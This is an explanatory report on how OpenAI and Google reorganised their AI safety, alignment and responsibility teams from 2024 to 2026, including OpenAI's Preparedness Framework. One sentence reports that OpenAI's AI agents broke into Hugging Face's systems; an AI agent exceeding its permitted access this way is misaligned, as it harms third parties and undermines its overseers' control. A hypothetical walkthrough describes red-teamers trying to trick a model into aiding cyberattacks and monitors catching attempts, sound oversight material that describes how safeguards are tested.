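On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Four directors led it: Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor. Five senior employees joined them, including Schulman, who headed alignment science, and the head of the Preparedness team, which tested models for severe risks. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

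The committee's independence was doubtful from the start because Altman, as chief executive, was responsible for many of the decisions it would examine. Fortune (2024) noted that his role could attract scrutiny. OpenAI was also under pressure to improve its oversight. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) reported that two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had criticised the company's governance in The Economist two days earlier.

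Schulman led alignment research for less than three months before leaving for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He did not repeat Leike's complaint, saying instead that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, the three people who had led this research since July 2023, had now all left within about three months.

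The board changed the committee in September. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman was leaving the committee and that it would gain new powers. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined OpenAI's board the month before, became the committee's chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US general. None of the five senior employees remained, so the committee was more independent of management but had less direct knowledge of the models.

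According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches and have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This was a formal power, but the wording left it unclear whether the committee could use it if the rest of the board disagreed. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the authority as the committee's own and did not mention the full board.

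The committee's power also depends on how well it is informed. It learns about a model's safety tests through briefings from the company's leaders, and OpenAI said it would also have regular contact with safety and security staff. If leaders play down a result, the committee depends on those employees to correct them. OpenAI's September announcement gives one example of a review, of the o1 model, which the company went on to release.

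### Exit agreements and the number who left

Employees leaving OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet. Kahn reported that their separation agreements banned them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the ban existed. If they broke the terms, OpenAI could take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Managers had also told employees that they would lose these shares if they refused to sign. For many, the equity was worth more than the rest of their pay from OpenAI.

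The terms became public in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, refused to sign them and spoke to the news site Vox. Altman said he had not known about the provision on equity and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would correct its paperwork. In its July reply to the senators, OpenAI promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms against current and former employees unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

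Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it probably affected what outsiders could learn, because employees who expect to lose a fortune have good reason to keep quiet. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. Even after OpenAI's promises, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked the company in August how it protected whistleblowers, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

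In the best-known estimate of the departures, Kokotajlo said that about 30 staff had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up".

Kokotajlo's figures are rough. They include people outside the Superalignment team, and the total depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. He had left OpenAI four months before the interview, though he still had friends there. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record but gave no figure of its own. Showing that the departure rate was unusually high would also require comparing it with the rate among OpenAI's other researchers over the same months.

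The weak-to-strong paper has 12 authors, and at least six of them had left OpenAI by the end of August: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. This count doesn't cover safety staff in general, but it confirms that OpenAI lost much of the group behind the team's best-known research in less than nine months.

### Where the research went

Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the team's former members had moved to other OpenAI teams where they could work on similar projects. It is less clear who took over the original goal. Its four-year deadline runs until July 2027, but after May 2024 OpenAI had no separate team whose main job was to meet it. In September 2024 the company said it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams again to bring them closer together, and the next month it closed AGI Readiness, a policy team.

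Leike moved to Anthropic at the end of May 2024 and started a team to work on many of the same subjects, including weak-to-strong generalization and the automation of alignment research. Schulman joined Anthropic about two months later. Both had led alignment research at OpenAI, but they no longer had access to its unreleased models and data. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June.

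OpenAI released the code for *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which made the paper's experiment easy for other researchers to repeat and build on. The company also announced $10 million in grants for outside work on aligning superhuman AI.

EleutherAI used a freely available model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) as supervisor and another with 8 billion as student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 question sets that could show a difference, which confirmed the basic effect on models from outside OpenAI. Most attempts to strengthen the effect failed. The confidence method did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 sets, a margin that could easily be due to chance. EleutherAI noted that the method might need larger models to work well, as OpenAI's results had suggested.

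Theorists tried to explain why the effect occurs. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) modelled mathematically how much the large model can improve on its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extended this work and proved that, under certain assumptions, the large model's advantage is at least as great as its disagreement with the supervisor. It also found that the supervisor has to be fairly good already, and that too much training on the supervisor's labels does harm.

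These conditions limit how much the method could help people supervise a superhuman system. These supervisors might not know whether their own judgements were good enough, or whether a model that disagreed with them was right. EleutherAI concluded that somebody would still have to check the model's answers against a source more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

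## OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, 2024–2026

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, five months after dissolving its Superalignment team, and broke up its Mission Alignment team early in 2026. The Superalignment team had studied how to control powerful AI systems. The other two worked mainly on the people and institutions around those systems, including whether OpenAI and governments were prepared for AGI and whether the company was keeping to its stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

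### What AGI Readiness did

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, had been at OpenAI for more than six years. He started as a research scientist on its policy team, then became head of policy research and finally senior adviser for AGI readiness. Fortune (2024) described his team's task as thinking about policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI.

Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board. His October 2024 essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI responsibly from the world's readiness to manage that AI, including by regulating OpenAI and its competitors. He disliked the idea that AGI would arrive at a single moment, and his team had been developing a scale of "levels of AI" to replace it.

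Brundage and his colleagues studied the kind of questions that would remain even if technical alignment succeeded. Suppose a company builds a model that can do almost any office job and always does what its user intends. The company must still decide who may use the model and whether its security is good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing it. Governments must decide who inspects the company and how to raise taxes if fewer people earn wages.

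Some of their work affected products directly. Brundage credited the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme and leading the work on its first several system cards. This is his own account, but both practices continued after he left.

### Brundage's judgement that nobody was ready

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree, and he pointed out that a company can be unready now but still on course to be ready in time. Whether OpenAI was on course would depend on its safety and security culture, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how difficult the technical problems were. He called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest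 of his career.

His judgement deserves weight because few people were better placed to make it. He had told executives and the board what he thought the gaps were but did not list them in the essay, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has since closed any of them.

He was more specific about why companies in general neglect safety. Their interests differ from society's because a company that skips a month of tests, for example, gets all the profit from launching early, while the public bears much of the harm from any accident. Companies also cannot see how carefully their rivals test, so each assumes the others are cutting corners and feels pressure to do the same. Brundage accepted that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, since customers avoid unreliable products. But he thought it would be irresponsible to rely on those incentives for risks that are unfamiliar, or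 unlikely but very severe.

### His reasons for leaving

Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024 and left two days later. He gave three reasons and said it was hard to tell which mattered most.

The first was that Brundage found it hard to publish on every subject he considered important, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but "for me the constraints have become too much". Timnit Gebru had also fought Google's review process, but her managers had ordered her to withdraw a particular paper, whereas Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of blocking one.

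He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased. He doubted that anyone could be fully impartial about an organisation while working there, and he said people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Appearing impartial mattered to him partly because he had changed his mind about forecasting. He had once argued that predicting when particular AI capabilities would arrive was not necessarily the best use of people's time, because many sensible policies did not depend on the date. By 2024 he thought most politicians would act only if they believed the matter was urgent, and that they often dismissed the industry's warnings as hype.

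Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already advised OpenAI's leaders on the company's readiness, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

He did not repeat Jan Leike's complaint from that May that safety had come second to products. He called OpenAI an exciting place to work, encouraged people to take jobs there, especially in safety and security, and said he was excited to see the company investing more in its safety culture. He wrote the essay while still an employee, and its acknowledgements thank Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for comments on drafts. His stated reasons are probably sincere, since they fit what he did next, but an essay written under these conditions was unlikely to criticise his managers.

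Obsolete's *End of an Era* called Brundage one of the last of OpenAI's old guard on safety and governance, and took his departure as another sign that the company "as we knew it, is dead". The loss of so many senior people in one year supports its description of Brundage, but its conclusion about the company goes well beyond anything he wrote.

### Where the staff and their projects went

OpenAI absorbed the AGI Readiness team into other teams. Brundage said the team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, would work under Aaron Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The rest would join other teams, which he did not name. He was also arranging to hand some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building the Mission Alignment team.

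It is unclear whether Brundage's departure caused the break-up. He said the economic researchers had belonged to AGI Readiness "until recently", which suggests that the team had started to shrink before he announced his departure. He did not mention this in his three reasons for leaving. OpenAI may already have planned to divide the team when he resigned, or it may have seen no point in keeping the team without him.

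Rosie Campbell's departure shows that some of the work no longer had a place at OpenAI. Campbell had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for outside developers using the company's models, and later worked with Brundage. Her work included tests for dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents, and whether AI systems could have experiences of their own. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that she had led a team called Policy Frontiers and that she published her farewell message to colleagues when she left in late 2024.

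Campbell wrote that after Brundage's exit and "the dissolution of the AGI Readiness team", she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively elsewhere. She thanked the company for supporting a neglected and "slightly weird" kind of policy research, but no longer saw a place for herself to continue it there. She was unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. She reminded her colleagues that the mission was more than building AGI, and asked them to take seriously that the company's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

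Campbell had worked at OpenAI for more than three years and evidently wanted to continue the same research. If she could not find anywhere in the company to do it, at least part of the team's agenda was probably assigned to no one after October. Hers is only one case, though, and other members of the team may have found suitable jobs inside the company.

The economic research is easier to follow because it kept a leader and a name, but its independence was disputed. In 2025 a researcher left OpenAI and accused it of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. An economist who had worked with the company told Wired anonymously that it was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology. Futurism's *Closed Book* relayed the claim and gave a possible example, a report led by Chatterji on how people worldwide used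 ChatGPT. The report presented the chatbot as creating economic value by raising productivity.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

Friedlander's point about expansion doesn't settle the matter, because a larger team can still avoid certain subjects. A favourable report about ChatGPT doesn't settle it either, since the report may simply be accurate. The accusation would be much stronger if a former employee could name a study with unwelcome results that managers had stopped. Even so, the dispute concerns the problem Brundage had described a year earlier, and it involves the part of his old team that remained most intact.

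### Brundage's work on auditing

Brundage planned to start or join a non-profit. He is now the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*, and works on independent auditing of AI companies.

He had explained in his essay that such work was needed because companies must be able to prove they are being careful without giving away valuable secrets or information that criminals could misuse. He compared this to arms control, where countries hesitate to sign agreements because proving compliance would mean revealing sensitive information.

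Suppose two rival companies would each spend two more months testing a new model if they knew that the other would do the same. Neither will share its test results, because they would reveal too much about how its model works. Each therefore assumes that the other won't do the extra testing, and launches early. An auditor could examine both companies in confidence and publish only whether each had done the promised tests. Each company could then wait without trusting its competitor.

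The arrangement works only if the companies give the auditor access, which gives them influence over it. Brundage faced a similar problem before he left OpenAI. The company offered his future organisation money, free use of its models through its API, and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. He welcomed the offer but had not decided whether to accept it, because doing so might reduce his independence or appear to. An auditor can turn down the money more easily than the access, which it needs to do its work.

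### What Mission Alignment was for

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced their resignations the same day.

Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and studied how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions while they learn by trial and error. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes his account in court in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Achiam said that at a meeting in 2018 he asked Musk whether developing AGI at Tesla would come at the expense of safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy and, in its inscription, urged him never to stop being a jackass for safety.

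His background and the team's name help explain why its work is often mistaken for technical alignment, which concerns how models behave, such as whether a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon when the request is phrased as a poem. Mission alignment concerns whether a company does what it has promised. For OpenAI, that would include whether selling its best model to a single government was compatible with benefiting all of humanity.

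Platformer, which broke the news that OpenAI had disbanded the Mission Alignment team, wrote that the team's purpose was to promote the company's mission. Some later reports described its work as that of a technical alignment team. Panda (2026), for example, wrote in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that its purpose was to keep the company's models safe and aligned. If that description were accurate, OpenAI would have shut down its alignment research for the second time in two years.

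The evidence favours Platformer's account. OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the impact of AI, according to Data Phoenix. Brundage's essay also supports this account, and it dates from the team's first weeks, before anyone had a reason to defend its closure. He was passing Achiam projects from a group that specialised in policy. A seven-person team taking on those projects could hardly have been the company's main centre for alignment research, which had previously been the job of the much larger Superalignment team.

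Technical alignment research also continued elsewhere in the company. In August 2026, about six months after Mission Alignment closed, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported a series of departures from OpenAI's "safety and alignment teams". Those teams therefore still existed, but this doesn't show how much alignment research OpenAI was doing by then.

OpenAI's phrase may make the team sound less important than it was, since a company that has just closed a team has reason to play down its role. Data Phoenix wrote that Mission Alignment was also supposed to check that the company's internal operations were consistent with its mission, which is more demanding than explaining the mission to people. The projects from AGI Readiness were presumably more than publicity too. The team was most likely a small group that combined communication, internal advice and some policy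 research, and did not train models.

In August 2026, OpenAI split up Preparedness, the team that tested its models for severe risks. CTech mistakenly listed the AGI readiness and mission alignment teams among that team's "predecessors". Preparedness already existed in May 2024, four months before OpenAI created Mission Alignment, and it did a different job.

### The end of the team in 2026

In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had moved Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams over the preceding weeks. OpenAI said the move was routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company and that the staff were doing similar work in their new roles, which it did not specify.

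OpenAI's explanation is plausible for such a small team, and no known quarrel, leaked memo or round of layoffs suggests another cause. But the company could give the same answer about almost any reorganisation, and it does not explain why OpenAI no longer needed a team it had announced only 17 months earlier. It is also harder to accept that the work simply continued, because any project that had passed from Brundage to Achiam and was still running now had to move for the second time in less than a year and a half, this time with its staff spread across the company.

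Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist. He described the job as "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond", and planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company. Data Phoenix noted that it was unclear whether he would have a team. The role overlapped with Brundage's earlier work on the world's readiness for AGI, but Achiam's description did not include OpenAI's own readiness, which Brundage had also worked on.

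Achiam kept the title for less than six months. In early July he announced that he would leave at the end of the month, after almost nine years at OpenAI. He said he had no specific reason for leaving and had thought about it for a long time, according to *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He wrote that the whole world now knew the "secret" of what AI could become, so he could probably pursue the mission outside the leading laboratories as well. Brundage had reached a similar conclusion 21 months earlier. OpenAI had not said whether anyone would succeed Achiam.

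吕 also wrote that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when he became chief futurist, and 徐 cited unnamed Silicon Valley analysts who said he no longer had a veto. If true, this would be the most important consequence of the reorganisation, but neither article gives evidence that he ever had such powers. The release procedures OpenAI published in 2024 gave Mission Alignment no role. Achiam may have had informal influence as a respected colleague of Altman's, and may have lost some of it when he stopped running a team.

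AGI Readiness was also an advisory body. Brundage could tell the board that OpenAI was unprepared, but he never claimed that he could make it wait. The two closures therefore probably did not change who could stop a model. OpenAI first gave up a group whose main job was to tell its leaders how prepared they were, and then the team that took over some of that group's projects.

### A new team for similar questions

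OpenAI soon set up another team in the same area. On 6 July 2026, just before Achiam announced his departure, Dean Ball joined the company to lead a group called strategic futures. Ball had been a senior AI adviser at the White House, where he was a principal author of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan. He reports to Kwon.

Ball arrived five months after Achiam lost his team and was not taking over Achiam's job. Although the timing is suggestive, these facts weaken 徐's account of the two moves as a single shift of power from idealists who cared about safety to insiders who knew Washington.

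According to 徐, the strategic futures team will draft policy proposals, lobby governments to adopt them, and advise OpenAI on questions such as how to regulate self-improving AI and how AGI will affect the job market. 徐 does not identify a source for this, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, OpenAI has revived much of AGI Readiness's agenda and given it to people who must also argue the company's case to regulators. Brundage had left partly because he thought outsiders were right to be wary of policy ideas from people in that position.

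## Google's responsibility teams, 2024–2026

Google changed the reporting lines of its responsibility teams at least four times between 2022 and 2026. The first two moves affected Responsible Innovation, the team under Jen Gennai that checked projects against the company's AI Principles. In April 2024 Google moved its responsible-AI researchers to Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, to bring them closer to the people building its models. In August 2026 news broke that it would move about 90 responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

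### How Responsible Innovation reviewed a project

Gennai helped write the AI Principles in 2017 and founded the team the following year. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes its members as experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice. The Ethical AI team had relied on research and friendly persuasion, whereas Responsible Innovation ran a formal procedure. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* sets out how it worked in 2022:

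1. A team starting on a model or feature could bring questions to experts during office hours, or ask for tests of whether it treated people fairly.
2. Before launch, the team could request an AI Principles review.
3. Reviewers rated the risk of harm, drawing on lessons from earlier cases, and worked with the team on any medium or high risks.
4. They approved the project, approved it with conditions or recommendations, or refused approval.
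5. If a new application might affect several product areas, the case went to the Advanced Technology Review Council for a final decision.

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defines risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. If reviewers scored harms from 1 to 100, a tool that left a patient's allergy out of a summary of medical notes ten times a month, a harm scored at 90, would get 900 points. An email feature that used the wrong pronoun for someone 2,000 times a month, a harm scored at 1, would get 2,000. The formula would rank the email feature as the greater risk, so reviewers still have to use their judgement about rare but severe harms. Google also asked them to consider the harm of not launching, such as illnesses that doctors might miss without a diagnostic tool.

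The most detailed published case is Imagen, a model that makes pictures from text. Reviewers saw that people could use it for deepfakes and pornography, and Google stopped it from generating people, even in internal tests. The ban disappointed employees who tried the model, especially because rival models had no such ban. Researchers then made 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could detect the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked photorealistic. Google still kept Imagen from the public that year, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

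Google had become more willing to release image generators by the following year. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes how the company weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation from photorealistic images of people against the benefits to small businesses that need pictures. It decided to release image generation with strict testing and filters. Google did not mention competition as a reason, though its own employees had been comparing Imagen with rival models a year earlier.

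The central reviewers handled hundreds of cases in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2023, over 500, as teams put generative AI into products. That implies roughly 250 reviews at most in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that year that it could draw on "thousands" of reviews since 2019. The larger figure may include cases handled by product divisions such as Cloud and Health, which had their own review committees.

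It is also unclear how much power reviewers had to reject a project. The 2022 post lists refusal as a possible outcome, but the annual report for the same year describes the result of a review as "launch guidance", with "more holistic rework" as the most serious outcome. Most projects won approval if their developers followed the reviewers' suggestions. Some had to return many times, including LaMDA, a conversational language model that had been through eleven reviews by the end of 2022.

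### The split of January 2024

In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, a change it called "a milestone moment". The reviewers then reported to managers who handled legal and business risks across the company. During 2023 Google tied AI reviews more closely to its general system for managing those risks. It also described a pre-launch process that checked early designs against laws and standards as well as the AI Principles. The number of cases had doubled, and a small team of ethics specialists could hardly have examined every product alone.

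Google split its responsible AI innovation team in January 2024. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that 90 percent of the team was moving to trust and safety, a group within global affairs, and that Gennai had left suddenly. Employees questioned whether Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

Moving the reviewers to trust and safety made some sense. Gennai had led user research there before she founded Responsible Innovation, and trust and safety staff deal with people who abuse products already on the market. Someone who has spent years removing scams will probably think of ways to misuse a chatbot that a philosopher would miss. But the reviewers lost the leader who had helped write the principles they applied, and their new division also had to defend the company's interests before governments. It is unclear whether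 their new managers could refuse to approve a project or whether other executives kept that power.

### The transfer to Google DeepMind

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that, as part of a wider reorganisation, the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that the company had recently moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was investing more in testing AI systems. These probably included Responsible Innovation.

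His stated reason is convincing, because in the same note he also moved Google Research's large-model teams to Google DeepMind. Responsible-AI researchers who stayed in Google Research would have been in a division that no longer trained the models they most needed to study. The responsible-AI researchers' transfer probably included what remained of the Ethical AI team, which had been part of Marian Croak's research organisation since Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left.

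Pichai also presented the reorganisation as a way to "simplify decisions and help us work better and faster", much as John Montgomery had cited pressure for speed when Microsoft shrank its ethics and society team. Closer safety work is compatible with speed if specialists catch a fault while it is still easy to fix, but the two conflict when a fault appears shortly before a launch. Pichai promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level" but did not say who would have the final word in such a conflict.

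Google DeepMind already had its own review body, the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates the lab's research, projects and collaborations. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, led the council in early 2026.

### The 2026 move to global affairs

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he said he would continue to work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise the lab's remaining leaders. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three anonymous DeepMind engineers said power was shifting from London, where the lab began, to Google's headquarters in California. One of them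 called the leadership change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" of the lab losing its independence.

Later that month, Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team into its global affairs unit. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the decision, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, which summarised her article in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

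Google was making other changes to the lab at the same time, so the move may have been part of a general effort to bring DeepMind under the company's control. If so, it is less likely that executives singled out the responsibility team, but such an effort would not explain why they moved the team to the lobbying division.

It is unclear how many of the 90 came from Google Research in 2024. Any who did were leaving the lab about two and a half years after Google moved them there to be near the models.

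### What moved and what stayed

The team did some of Google's work on severe risks as well as research on present harms. The evidence about its tasks is fairly good, but the evidence about the rest of the lab's safety work is much weaker:

| Function | Where it went | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Global affairs | Wall Street Journal, relayed by Shopifreaks |
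| Research on how chatbots affect users psychologically | Global affairs | Wall Street Journal, relayed by Shopifreaks |
| Teams for model behaviour, privacy and security | Stayed in Google DeepMind | An unsigned summary |
| Technical AGI safety research | Probably stayed | Inference |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Unclear | – |
| Ownership of the Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear | – |

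The unsigned summary, Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, cites no source for its list, so the third row needs confirmation. Technical AGI safety researchers probably stayed at DeepMind, because their work is not among the tasks reported as moving and some research groups remained there.

The council reviews the lab's work, so it matters more than its uncertain place in the table suggests. The team that moved was probably King's own, given her title. If she still helps lead the council, someone from outside the lab now has a say over its projects. If she gave up her seat, the council may have lost its main responsibility specialist.

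The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's policy for identifying and reducing severe risks from advanced models. Whoever manages it needs the results of weapons tests, but the people who run those tests now work in another division. Google says its safety work runs from the earliest stages of research to monitoring after launch. The early part now depends partly on how willingly the lab shares information with global affairs. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* notes that Google's latest annual report describes several layers of oversight, though these help only if the people in one of them learn about a problem in time.

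### The staff's objections and Google's case

Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also lists the team's ability to detect threats among the concerns, and DIGITIMES specifically mentions cybersecurity threats in new models. Some employees asked to join research groups that were staying in the lab, but Google refused.

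These articles seem to rely largely on the Journal's report, so they do not confirm one another. The refused transfers still show that some staff objected strongly enough to try to leave the team. Google may have had a sensible reason to refuse, since a team that loses its most experienced testers during a move might stop working.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. If trust and safety is still part of global affairs, the staff who test models would now share a division with many of the former Responsible Innovation reviewers.

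The argument suits some of the team's work better than the rest. If a lonely teenager starts talking to a chatbot for six hours a day, the signs appear in a product that people already use, and a trust and safety team may spot them before the lab does. But tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are most useful before anyone outside the company can use the model, so the people who run them have more to lose from leaving the lab.

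Google's reasons for the two moves are also in tension, since it wanted responsibility staff near the developers in 2024 and near each other in 2026. Both aims are reasonable, and the balance between them may have changed as Google put Gemini into more products. But in its published explanation, Google does not address what the testers would lose by moving away from the developers.

### Why distance can help and harm

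A tester who works beside the developers of a new model might hear from an engineer over lunch that the team has just added thousands of biology papers to the training data. If she repeated her tests and found that the model now gave dangerous advice about viruses, a manager who had promised a release date might ask her to describe the result as preliminary.

Now suppose she works in a separate division. Her manager there has no release date to protect and would report the result in full. But she does not have lunch with the engineer, so she never hears about the biology papers. She tests last month's version of the model and finds nothing wrong.

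The two effects can offset each other, as in this hypothetical example. A model has ten serious faults. Testers inside the lab find eight, but their managers play down three, so senior executives hear about five. Testers outside the lab report everything they find, but they find only four, so the executives know less even though the testers are more independent. If the lab had to hand over every new version and explain each change to the training data, the outside testers might find seven faults, and moving testing outside the lab would be an improvement.

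According to Daily News, the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. If so, its members could continue to run large tests, but they would still need the developers to tell them what had changed in the model and which version the company planned to release.

Global affairs is also an awkward place for staff who need independence. Its managers may care less about release dates than the lab does, but they have their own reasons to dislike bad news. A lobbyist who tells legislators that Google's models are safe will not welcome a test result that suggests otherwise. The staff could therefore lose access to the developers without becoming freer to criticise the company. Google could instead have chosen the Office of Compliance and Integrity, where it put Responsible Innovation in 2022. That office was also separate from the developers and was not responsible for lobbying.

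## OpenAI merges safety with research, July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, as Google prepared to move its testers out of its AI lab, OpenAI brought its safety teams closer to research. In July it placed them under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research. Later that month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Financial Times later reported that at the end of July OpenAI also disbanded Preparedness, the team that tested its models for severe risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

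### What the Preparedness team was for

In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI announced that it was setting up a dedicated team to research and monitor catastrophic risks from its models. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the Preparedness team responsible for running tests, forecasting new dangers and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee.

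The AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams had mostly given advice, while Preparedness produced the results on which OpenAI was supposed to base its decisions about releasing models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the latest published version of the policy, tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI chose them because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit the criteria, and said it would address that risk through other rules.

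Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High level would significantly increase a danger that already exists, while a model at the Critical level could create a danger with no ready precedent. The cybersecurity rules show how much depends on the difference:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them | Secure the model against theft, prevent misuse before public release, and guard against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale use inside the company |
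| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

### A model goes through the Framework

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model in two months. Testers give 50 hacking tasks to a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and equip it with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same advantages. The model solves 41 tasks, and OpenAI had decided beforehand that solving 30 would suggest it had reached High.

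The testers put this in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept the result or ask for a closer study, and here asks for the study. Outside experts have the model attack a well-defended web browser. It finds a previously unknown flaw and breaks in, but only after an expert helps it past one obstacle. The group concludes that the model is High, not Critical. OpenAI treats any such result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since better tools might later let the same model do more.

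Staff then write a Safeguards Report. They hired people to try to trick the model into helping with attacks, and its refusals and filters stopped 97 of 100 attempts. Monitoring caught two of the other three in time. The group must judge whether one success in 100 is low enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger protection, and in this case it recommends waiting.

The chief executive, or someone he names, can accept the remaining risk and release the model anyway. OpenAI states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so it would be hard to overrule the group without them finding out, though outsiders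 might never learn of it.

If the model had broken into many such systems without the expert's help, it would have met the Critical threshold. OpenAI would then have had to stop development until it had worked out what protection a Critical model needs, even if it had no plan to release the model.

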